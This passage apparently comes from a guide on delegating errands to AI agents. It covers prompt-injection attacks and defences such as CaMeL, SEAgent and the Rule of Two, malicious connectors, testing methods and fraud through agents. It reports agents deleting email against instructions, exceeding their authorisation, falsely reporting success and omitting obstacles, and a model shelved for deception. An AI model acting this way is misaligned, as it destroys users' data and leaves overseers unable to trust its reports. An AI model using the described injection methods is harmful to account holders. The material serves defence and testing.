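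Attackers can also adapt to these defences, which is a bigger weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including trained models and filters. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Anthropic's September results show the same effect on newer models. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learns from its failures. Against Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios, the original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and a version with longer, more varied training succeeded in 90.93%. Probes reduced the second figure to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts at every scenario. Shade had practised on these scenarios, which a real attacker couldn't do, and the tasks involved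 code rather than errands. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a low success rate as a fixed property of a model.

The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when probes were used. All of the successes without probes happened when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was answering. Anthropic's products pass requests to that model if a filter suspects they concern hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, though these may have been easier cases, since they hadn't triggered the filter. An account holder who picks a robust model may therefore get a weaker one for part of a task.

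A newer or more capable model isn't always more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for presenting Mythos 5 reassuringly when the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

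### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

A different approach accepts that hostile text may fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed a system called CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the account holder asks an agent to find the registration desk's opening time in the organiser's last email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL would work roughly like this:

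1. A planning model reads only the account holder's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the time and creates a calendar entry.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. At the extraction step, a second model reads the email. This model has no tools and can only return the value the program asked for.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every tool call.

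If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't forward anything because the program has no forwarding step. The model that wrote the program never saw the email, so the instruction couldn't have added one. In this case, the attacker can at most supply a wrong opening time.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. It works least well when the steps depend on the untrusted text. If someone asks an agent to "do what Alice asks in her email", the planning model can't write the program without the contents of that email.

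The planner never reads the hostile text, so an attacker can't influence it by improving the wording. An attacker can still corrupt the values the program uses. For example, a hotel page could give a false price or the wrong contact address, and the program would use it unless a rule blocked it. CaMeL also can't prevent a false summary of a hostile page, because the summary is derived from that page's text.

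Isolation alone protects an agent less well than this. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, gives each tool its own model and has a central model coordinate them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past this protection by planting text in a database that the system later consulted. IsolateGPT also completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

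### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL's fourth step is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. One label records whether a stranger could have written the data, and another records who may see it. Software can then enforce rules such as "never send mailbox contents to an address that came from a web page". Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow control.

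Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, software that keeps a graph of how information has moved between agents, tools and databases, each labeled for its sensitivity and trustworthiness. Before a tool call, SEAgent checks the path the information has taken against a list of policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. Someone could, for instance, let an agent read messages from guests and unlock the front door, but forbid it to unlock the door because of something a guest wrote.

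SEAgent reduced successful attacks to 0% on the benchmarks Ji and colleagues used, which included AgentDojo, and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. It balances security and usefulness better than CaMeL, but only if someone writes the right policies and labels. If the rules are too strict, one untrusted email can make the agent treat the whole session as untrusted and ask for permission before almost every later action.

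The 0% figure covers only the attacks in those benchmarks. An attacker who knew the policies would look for harmful actions that they permit. Rewording the attack wouldn't help, because the policies don't depend on how a model interprets text. For filters that do, Ji and colleagues warn that attackers can optimise their text to avoid detection or hijack the defending model as well.

A simpler version of this protection, such as Progent's runtime policy, checks each tool call without tracking where the data in it came from.

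### Meta's Rule of Two and logged-out browsing

An account holder can't add CaMeL or SEAgent to a commercial assistant, but can avoid giving it the dangerous combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted content
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
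- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. An agent that reads the inbox and writes summaries satisfies the rule as long as it can't send anything out, including through links and images. The rule also allows an agent to send messages from a private account if it reads nothing from strangers.

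Willison discussed the rule alongside *The Attacker Moves Second*, which supports it. If attackers can defeat most filters, a limit that works even when the model obeys the attacker is more dependable than a filter. But Willison objected that Meta had labelled every combination of two as safe. An agent that reads hostile pages and can change things may do damage without access to private data, for example by ordering the wrong product or deleting a shared file. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

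Meta published no benchmark results with the rule, so its effect on how many tasks agents complete is unknown. The table of everyday tasks suggests that the rule makes agents less autonomous. An agent can still answer email, schedule meetings, shop and book hotels, but someone has to approve its actions, and people are poor at spotting bad requests after many approval prompts.

Logged-out browsing is the easiest way to apply the rule. The agent still reads untrusted pages, but its browser has no session cookies, so a hostile page can't use the agent to open the user's mailbox or shop account. This would have stopped the attack on Comet at its first step. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommended for tasks that didn't need the user's accounts.

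Logged-out mode rules out tasks such as changing an existing booking. This is a small loss for travel, because Comet's users asked for searches far more often than for bookings. Attackers can't get around the missing logins by writing cleverer text, but they can still influence what the agent recommends or steal anything the account holder included in the conversation, such as a passport number.

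### Hostile connectors

A connector can itself be malicious. The model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so whoever writes the description can include instructions to the model. The connector also receives the inputs to every call and holds credentials for the service, so it can steal data without deceiving the model.

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on an unofficial connector for Postmark, a service that sends email. Its first 15 versions worked as expected, so anyone who examined one of them when installing it would have found nothing wrong. The next version secretly sent a copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer.

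OpenClaw and similar agents also use skills, which are packages of instructions that can include programs. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, too many for anyone to review carefully.

Most of the defences above rely on the tools not being malicious. SEAgent, for instance, is designed for tools from a trusted supplier. Account holders should therefore use connectors from the service or the company that makes the assistant, remove the ones they no longer need, and be suspicious of an update that requests new permissions.

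### Whether a robust model is enough

The argument for relying on the model to resist attacks is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder reported in July that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browser agents, since no attack succeeded in Anthropic's tests with auto mode. Fable 5.1 then had the same result. People accept imperfect protection elsewhere, including in spam filters, and every added limit makes an agent less useful. If the worst an attack can cause is a bad product recommendation, a success rate of 0.1% is low enough to ignore.

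How much effort to spend on protection depends on what the agent can access. Suppose an agent encounters 20 attacks a year and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 2%. If a successful attack costs the account holder $30, the expected loss is about 60 cents a year, which isn't worth much time to prevent. If the agent can read a mailbox that receives password-reset links, a successful attack might cost $5,000, which raises the expected loss to about $100 a year. The number of attacks is a guess, and a single determined attacker could change the result completely.

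OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder also noted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. Results from Shade support them, since its stronger version raised the success rate of attacks against one model from under 3% to over 90% without any change to the model. A rule that keeps the agent out of the user's mailbox remains just as effective when attackers improve.

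The evidence supports relying on a model's own resistance to attacks only if the model is one of the most robust and the work is low-stakes, such as searching public pages or drafting text that a person will read before using it. With most of the other companies' models in the September test, an attacker who could try 15 times had roughly a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of succeeding. Many assistants don't make clear which model is answering, so their users can't assume the lower rate of the most robust models. For anything that combines private data with the power to send or buy, the limits should be outside the model, with the model's robustness as an additional layer.

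### The conference trip in separate sessions

The account holder can apply the Rule of Two to the conference trip by dividing it into four sessions, each in a new conversation with only the access it needs:

| Session | Untrusted content | Private data | What the agent can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the calendar | None | Busy times | Nothing |
| Search for flights and hotels | Public web pages | Dates and budget | Nothing, apart from opening pages |
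| Book | The airline's and hotel's pages | Traveller's details, virtual cards | Two purchases |
| Add the trip to the calendar and email the organiser | None | The itinerary | Calendar entries and one email |

Letting the agent read only busy times also prevents strangers from using calendar invitations to give it instructions, because the titles and notes of events never reach the model.

The booking session is the only one with all three properties, so the agent needs the account holder's confirmation before each purchase. The virtual cards limit the loss if they miss something. The agent can't access the mailbox or calendar during this session, so a hostile hotel page can get little beyond the details the hotel would receive anyway.

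Text copied from one session to another can carry a prompt injection. If the agent saves a hotel's description in one session and uses it in another to write to the organiser, the second session also contains untrusted content. The account holder should pass on only the facts the second session needs, such as the flight number, arrival time and hotel address, and check them against the booking confirmations first.

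## Finding the agent's own mistakes before they reach the account

An agent can damage an account without anyone attacking it. Splitting the conference trip into sessions keeps a malicious hotel page away from the mailbox, but the agent can still misread the date on a legitimate page or email the organiser an arrival time that is wrong by an hour. Each kind of mistake tends to show up in a particular place, so the account holder can check for it there.

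| Mistake | How it shows | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The order names a different fare, room or product | Compare the shop's own checkout page with the request before paying |
| Wrong date | The price is right but the day isn't | Check the weekday as well as the date, since a mismatch between them reveals an error |
| Wrong time zone | A calendar entry differs from the ticket, usually by whole hours | Display the time zone next to both times |
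| Wrong recipient | A stranger replies, or the expected person never does | Read the full address or channel name before sending |
| Ignored constraint | The total exceeds the budget, or a flight overlaps a meeting | A rule outside the model that adds up prices; a written list of constraints for the rest |
| Repeated booking or payment | Two confirmation numbers or two charges | Look for an existing booking before any retry |
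| Action beyond the request | A change nobody requested, such as added insurance | Compare the whole account before and after |
| Deleted data | Fewer messages or events than before | Count them before and after; withhold the delete tool |
| False report of success | The agent reports a booking, but no confirmation exists | Look in the account itself |

Time zone errors can look correct. Suppose the conference city is an hour ahead of home and the return flight leaves at 8:30 p.m. local time. If the agent enters 8:30 p.m. in the home time zone, the calendar entry matches the ticket while the traveller is at home. In the conference city, the phone switches to local time and shows the flight at 9:30 p.m., an hour after it leaves.

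Repeated payments usually begin with a timeout, which happens when software stops waiting for a reply. If an airline's system doesn't reply in time, the agent can't tell whether the booking went through, so a retry may buy a second ticket. Developers can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. When the airline's system receives a code it has already processed, it returns the first booking instead of making another.

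This works only if the airline supports such keys, and an agent that clicks "Pay" on a website can't add one. On the conference trip, the agent also has no access to the mailbox, so it can't look for a confirmation email. After a timeout, it should stop and let the account holder check whether the booking went through.

### Which mistakes people report

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled a task. They found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions made up 13.0%, departures from an agreed plan 11.5%, false reports of what the agent had done 10.3%, and work outside the task 7.5%.

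These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, so they don't measure how often an agent gets a booking wrong. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the combined share for ignored instructions, departures from plans and two smaller categories fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions while people have started to give them larger tasks.

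They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five kinds of failure after reading descriptions of them. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when asked to recall one they had experienced. People who rely on noticing mistakes as they happen will probably miss some of the worst, which is a reason to decide on the checks in advance.

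### Deleted email, a misdirected bank balance and expensive eggs

The best-known incident without an attacker involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who connected the agent OpenClaw to her real inbox on 23 February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

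The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. The real inbox was much bigger. A model can work from only a limited amount of text, so when a task grows too long, the software replaces earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

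The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds. Either way, the rule about waiting for approval existed only in the text the model was working from. An access token without permission to delete would still have blocked deletions after the instruction disappeared.

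*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a Business Insider story about a different mistake. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to send a monthly report on his personal bank accounts to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, the agent instead posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to a company Slack channel called "Exec-team".

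The agent had read-only access to the bank accounts, so it couldn't move money but could still expose information. Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. A confirmation showing the full destination might have revealed the error, and giving the finance agent its own connections would have made it impossible.

Unwanted purchases are less well documented. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen through his Instacart account for about $31, including fees, without asking him. Cui and colleagues also mention unauthorised purchases, but cite a security company's article about retail fraud.

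Other reports are harder to assess. In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). The claim is unverified. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, and we can't calculate a failure rate from known cases without knowing how many tasks went well.

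### How often agents go beyond the request

To measure this, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and develops them into 286 simulated tasks. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, shopping and office work. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would go beyond it.

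The simulation lets the agent carry out the forbidden actions, to test whether it will hold back when nothing stops it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers the limits. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total.

Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included a forbidden action, so completion doesn't show that an agent followed its instructions. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

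In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when the task contained only ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when it contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way agents can overstep without a malicious instruction. In its tests, a permitted tool call returns a realistic detail that makes an unauthorised next step seem natural. For example, a hotel's reply might mention that an airport transfer is available, and the agent might book one.

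Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, program, effort and area. This doesn't show that consulting the user prevents overstepping, because agents might ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise.

SmarterArticles interprets the 19.2% figure to mean that the assistant oversteps about one time in five. That overstates the rate for ordinary errands, because the tasks were drawn from known failures and included pressures that made overstepping more likely. But the researchers counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others.

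How often an agent exceeds its instructions also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% to 18.9% of Zhang and colleagues' runs, depending on the agent program. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, the same model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that an agent most needs watching when it can't finish a task in the permitted way, for example when no flight and hotel fit the budget.

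### τ-bench and its successors

The most widely used test of whether agents complete service tasks correctly is τ-bench (tau-bench). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. A test runs like this:

1. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure.
2. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change records in a simulated airline or shop. It also has to follow the company's written policy.
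3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

The agent in τ-bench works for an airline or shop, so the test isn't a perfect model of a personal assistant. But the agent has to get many of the same details right, including dates, flights, products and payment cards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench because its tasks naturally lead to realistic failures, such as unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests.

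In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 airline tasks. By 2026, leading models scored between 84% and 90% on the airline tasks in *XYEval* (2026), which used the later version, τ²-bench. *XYEval* also repeated the tasks with misleading suggestions added:

| Model | Airline | Airline, with misleading suggestions | Retail | Retail, with misleading suggestions |
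|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0% | 42.0% | 87.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0% | 64.0% | 88.6% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% | 52.0% | 89.5% | 78.1% |

A bad suggestion can therefore be worse than none. An account holder who wants a cheap flight should state the goal and the limits, and leave out guesses about how to find one.

Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. While translating τ-bench into Japanese for *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of its airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and never said which to use, so the agent had to guess. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8% in Japanese, compared with 27.8% on the original English versions. The same ambiguity arises in real accounts, and the account holder can avoid it by saying which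 card to use.

Across all of *J-tau*, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on airline tasks and 84.5% on retail. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

Yano and colleagues also found that the original scoring left out runs in which the agent repeatedly gave an empty or malformed reply. Counting these as failures reduced the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 93.3% to 28.7%. Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), changing that model raised another model's retail score from 57.0% to 80.7%. Scores from separate papers are therefore a poor way to choose between two assistants whose scores differ by only a few points.

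Tasks that require more reading remain difficult. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a banking test in which the agent must search 698 documents for the right procedure. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the tasks at launch, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has since recorded 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max. Sierra observed that many models took the expected actions correctly but then took others that weren't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a replacement card.

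Speech makes even familiar tasks harder. In Sierra's March results, text agents that reason before replying scored about 85%, while voice agents scored 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it often couldn't identify the customer, and the rest of the call failed.

### From one success to many

An agent that books correctly once may fail the next time on the same request. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

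pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the researchers then average it over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its pass^1 is 80%, but its pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as mathematics, where someone can discard the failures, but it is misleading for purchases because a failed attempt may already have bought the wrong ticket.

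The same arithmetic applies to a series of different errands. If an agent succeeds at each task 98% of the time and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing 50 in a row is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. An account holder who gives the agent one task a week would have roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one failure within a year.

Independence often fails, though, and the result can be very different with the same 98% average:

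- If one kind of task in 50 always fails, such as booking a flight that lands after midnight, someone who does all 50 kinds will certainly have a failure. Someone who never takes such flights will have none.
- If everything fails on 2% of days because a connector is broken, 50 tasks on one day have a 98% chance of all succeeding.

Test results show that failures cluster by task. On Sierra's banking test, GPT-5.5 had a pass^1, the average success rate for a single attempt, of 37.4%. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, its pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task, would be about 2% (0.374^4). It was 20.6%, because the model could do some tasks reliably and rarely or never managed others.

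*Divergent Paths* (2026) shows the same pattern over many more repetitions. Three models, all weaker than the current leaders, each attempted 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. Each model had mixed results on only 94 to 123 of the tasks, and either always succeeded or always failed on each of the others. Testing an agent on the tasks they intend to delegate therefore gives account holders more useful information than a single average score.

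### False reports and unmentioned obstacles

A mistake does more damage when the agent reports success, because the account holder has no reason to check. In one complaint collected by Mittal and colleagues, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. On the conference trip, the agent could similarly say it had emailed the organiser when the email was still a draft.

An agent can also mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

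People who use the models in another product may not benefit from those instructions. An AI travel agent with this fault might fail to open a hotel's cancellation terms, book the room anyway and report only the price. The account holder can ask it to list anything it couldn't check, which should help but still relies on the agent reporting accurately.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an intermediate version, before its public release. The model had reportedly shown increased deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October for complex work with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports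 that the company confirmed the decision.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been an improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version fell short of OpenAI's own standard, and the one after that was better in some respects and worse in others. An account holder can't assume that an update preserves the behaviour they tested, so they should repeat the most important tests after each one.

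### Testing an agent before it gets the real account

A company that offers an agent to its staff or customers should take all these steps. An individual can do a smaller version in an afternoon.

1. **Make a copy with dummy data.** Create a second mailbox and calendar and fill them with invented messages and events. Yue's experience shows that the copy should be about as large and untidy as the real account. Every address in it should belong to the tester, so that a mistaken email reaches nobody else.
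2. **Write down the correct final state.** For the trip, this might be one return flight, one two-night stay, six calendar entries, one sent email and no other changes.
3. **Run the task and inspect the account.** Look at the orders, sent mail, calendar and deleted items. The agent's closing message isn't evidence of what it did.
4. **Read the log of tool calls.** An agent can reach the correct final state in an unacceptable way, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". For instance, it might open private messages it didn't need, which leaves the mailbox unchanged.
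5. **Cause some failures on purpose.** Agents that do well when everything works may behave differently after an error, as the tests of over-privileged tools showed.
6. **Repeat the task with variations.** Change the dates, cities, prices and wording, and run each version several times.

Purchases are the hardest part to simulate, because airlines don't offer practice bookings to the public. Developers can build a simulated shop or use a payment company's test mode. An account holder can tell the agent to stop at the last page before payment and compare that page with the request.

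These deliberate failures would suit the conference trip:

| Failure | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The booking succeeds but the reply never arrives | Look for the booking or ask, without paying again |
| The card issuer declines the payment | Report it, without trying another card |
| No flight and hotel fit within $900 | Report this and ask what to change |
| The page with the cancellation terms won't load | Mention that it couldn't check them |
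| Two contacts share the organiser's name | Ask which one is right |
| The conference city is in another time zone | Enter local times with the correct zone |
| The account holder presses stop on their phone | Make no further tool calls |

To test whether an agent books twice, a developer can make the simulated airline complete the purchase but send no reply. An account holder using a finished product usually can't run this test and has to rely on the virtual card's total limit to block a second charge.

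After these tests, the agent can move to the real account in stages. It starts with read-only access, and the account holder compares its answers with events they already know about. Next it prepares drafts and shopping baskets, but a person sends the emails and places the orders. Then it gets a few live actions that do little harm if they go wrong and are easy to undo, such as adding entries to a separate calendar. Each stage needs its own permissions, because an instruction to "only draft" can disappear as Yue's did.

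### How many successful trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So someone who runs 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

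A convenient approximation is that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. It is slightly too high for small numbers, so this table uses the exact formula:

| Trials, all successful | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures. A tester who fixes the fault has to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

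The result applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Three hundred successful bookings of the same flight provide almost no information about hotels, or about flights that cross midnight. Variety matters because failures cluster. If a tester runs 30 different bookings ten times each and all 300 trials succeed, the agent could still always get up to about 10% of other bookings of the same general type wrong, because the test covered only 30 kinds of booking. The tester would need 300 different bookings to bring that figure down to 1%.

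Yue's test inbox had a similar problem. The agent behaved well there for several weeks, which may have been strong evidence about small inboxes, but the test never included more mail than the model could process at once.

### Testing the conference trip

Few people will run 300 tests before one trip, but an account holder might run ten. They could use a copy of their calendar with an invented 4 p.m. meeting, and replace the organiser's email address with a second address of their own. They would vary the dates and prices, stop the agent before payment, and include whichever failures from the table they can arrange. If all ten tests succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Ten tests are therefore enough to expose a common fault, such as entering every flight in the wrong time zone, but not to justify removing the confirmations.

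The live bookings can provide one more test. Once the agent has found both a flight and a hotel with free cancellation, it can reserve the room first. The account holder then checks the dates, name, price and terms in the hotel's confirmation email. If any of these are wrong, the account holder can cancel the room at no cost and find out what happened before the agent buys the $380 flight.

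## Preventing fraud, account theft and rule-breaking through agents

Tests of an agent measure how well it carries out instructions, regardless of who gives them. An agent that books a conference trip perfectly will work just as well for a thief who has logged in to the account holder's assistant, or for an account holder who wants to cheat a shop. Sellers can also design listings that make an agent choose a worse product. Many experiments have tested sellers' influence, but the evidence about thieves comes from a few incidents, and there is even less evidence about dishonest account holders.

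### Stolen accounts and stolen tokens

Thieves have long used software to try leaked passwords on many sites. A script written for one shop usually fails at another, but an agent can navigate an unfamiliar site, read the order history and work out what is worth taking. It can also speed up the attack. The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, describes a case that Google published in September, in which an attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

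A thief who gets into a victim's agent can use its connectors without the passwords for the mailbox, calendar or shop. The agent's login needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive account it can reach. A passkey, a login key that stays on the person's devices, is a good choice because a fake website can't collect it.

Thieves can also steal an agent's access tokens. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers used the tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched that data for passwords and other keys. They didn't have to deceive the chat assistant, because the tokens worked without it. The attack is good evidence that stolen agent tokens cause harm, although tokens from any other connected software would have carried the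 same risk.

Services can make a copied token useless by tying it to a private key. With DPoP, an extension to OAuth, the agent's software holds the private key and the token identifies the matching public key. The software signs each request and the service checks the signature, which a thief who has only the token can't produce. DPoP doesn't stop someone who has taken over the assistant account, because the legitimate software signs their requests.

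### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes the company's report, which describes months of preparation:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered version of a programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
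2. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and interviewed a second engineer. They persuaded this engineer to download a coding exercise containing malware onto a work computer.
3. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to break into the machines of the first engineer and a third.
4. On the first engineer's machine, they found a token that let them deploy software on Binance's systems.
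5. On 29 October, they logged on to the third engineer's computer and used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script.

The script attacked the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. The attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

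Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. He said the attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods that didn't require an AI model, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the AI tool helped the attackers reach the other two machines. It may have had permission to run commands on them, or held credentials that the attackers could read. The case is therefore weak evidence about how AI models behave under attack, but it shows that a company's AI tool can give an intruder a route to other employees' computers. Before Binance published its report, 이 advised companies to check what their AI tools are doing and to be able to cut off access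 at once. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

### Account holders who break the rules

Some people misuse their own accounts. They might buy more concert tickets than the limit allows, open new accounts to collect welcome discounts, or claim a refund for a parcel that arrived.

People used ordinary bots to evade ticket limits long before AI agents. In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission announced settlements with three New York ticket brokers, which it accused of using ticket-buying software and hundreds of fictitious accounts to buy tens of thousands of tickets. These were the first cases under the BOTS Act, a 2016 law that bans people from evading ticket limits.

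Agents let people who can't program automate sign-up and refund fraud. An agent can fill in different sign-up forms and adapt when a site changes them. It can also answer a shop's questions about a refund claim and word each complaint differently, which makes fraud harder to detect by looking for repeated wording. Honest customers will use agents for refunds too, and may claim for late parcels they wouldn't have bothered to pursue themselves, so a rise in claims is poor evidence of fraud.

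The case for concern is mostly this reasoning about cost and effort. Shops would have trouble measuring the problem, because they often can't tell from their records whether an agent or the account holder acted. The agent that got round a gym's booking rules shows that agents can find loopholes without being asked, but one incident doesn't show how often people exploit this ability.

An agent's developer can train it to refuse obvious abuse, such as a request to open 50 accounts at one shop. But an account holder can ask for each account in a separate conversation. The agent also can't tell whether a customer's kettle is really broken when they ask for a refund.

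Shops can choose limits that are harder to evade. If each account can buy four tickets, someone with 50 accounts can buy 200. A limit per payment card makes this harder, although one person can create many virtual card numbers. A limit per delivery address also affects honest people who live together. For returns, the shop can wait until the delivery company has scanned the parcel before refunding the customer.

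### How sellers influence an agent's choice

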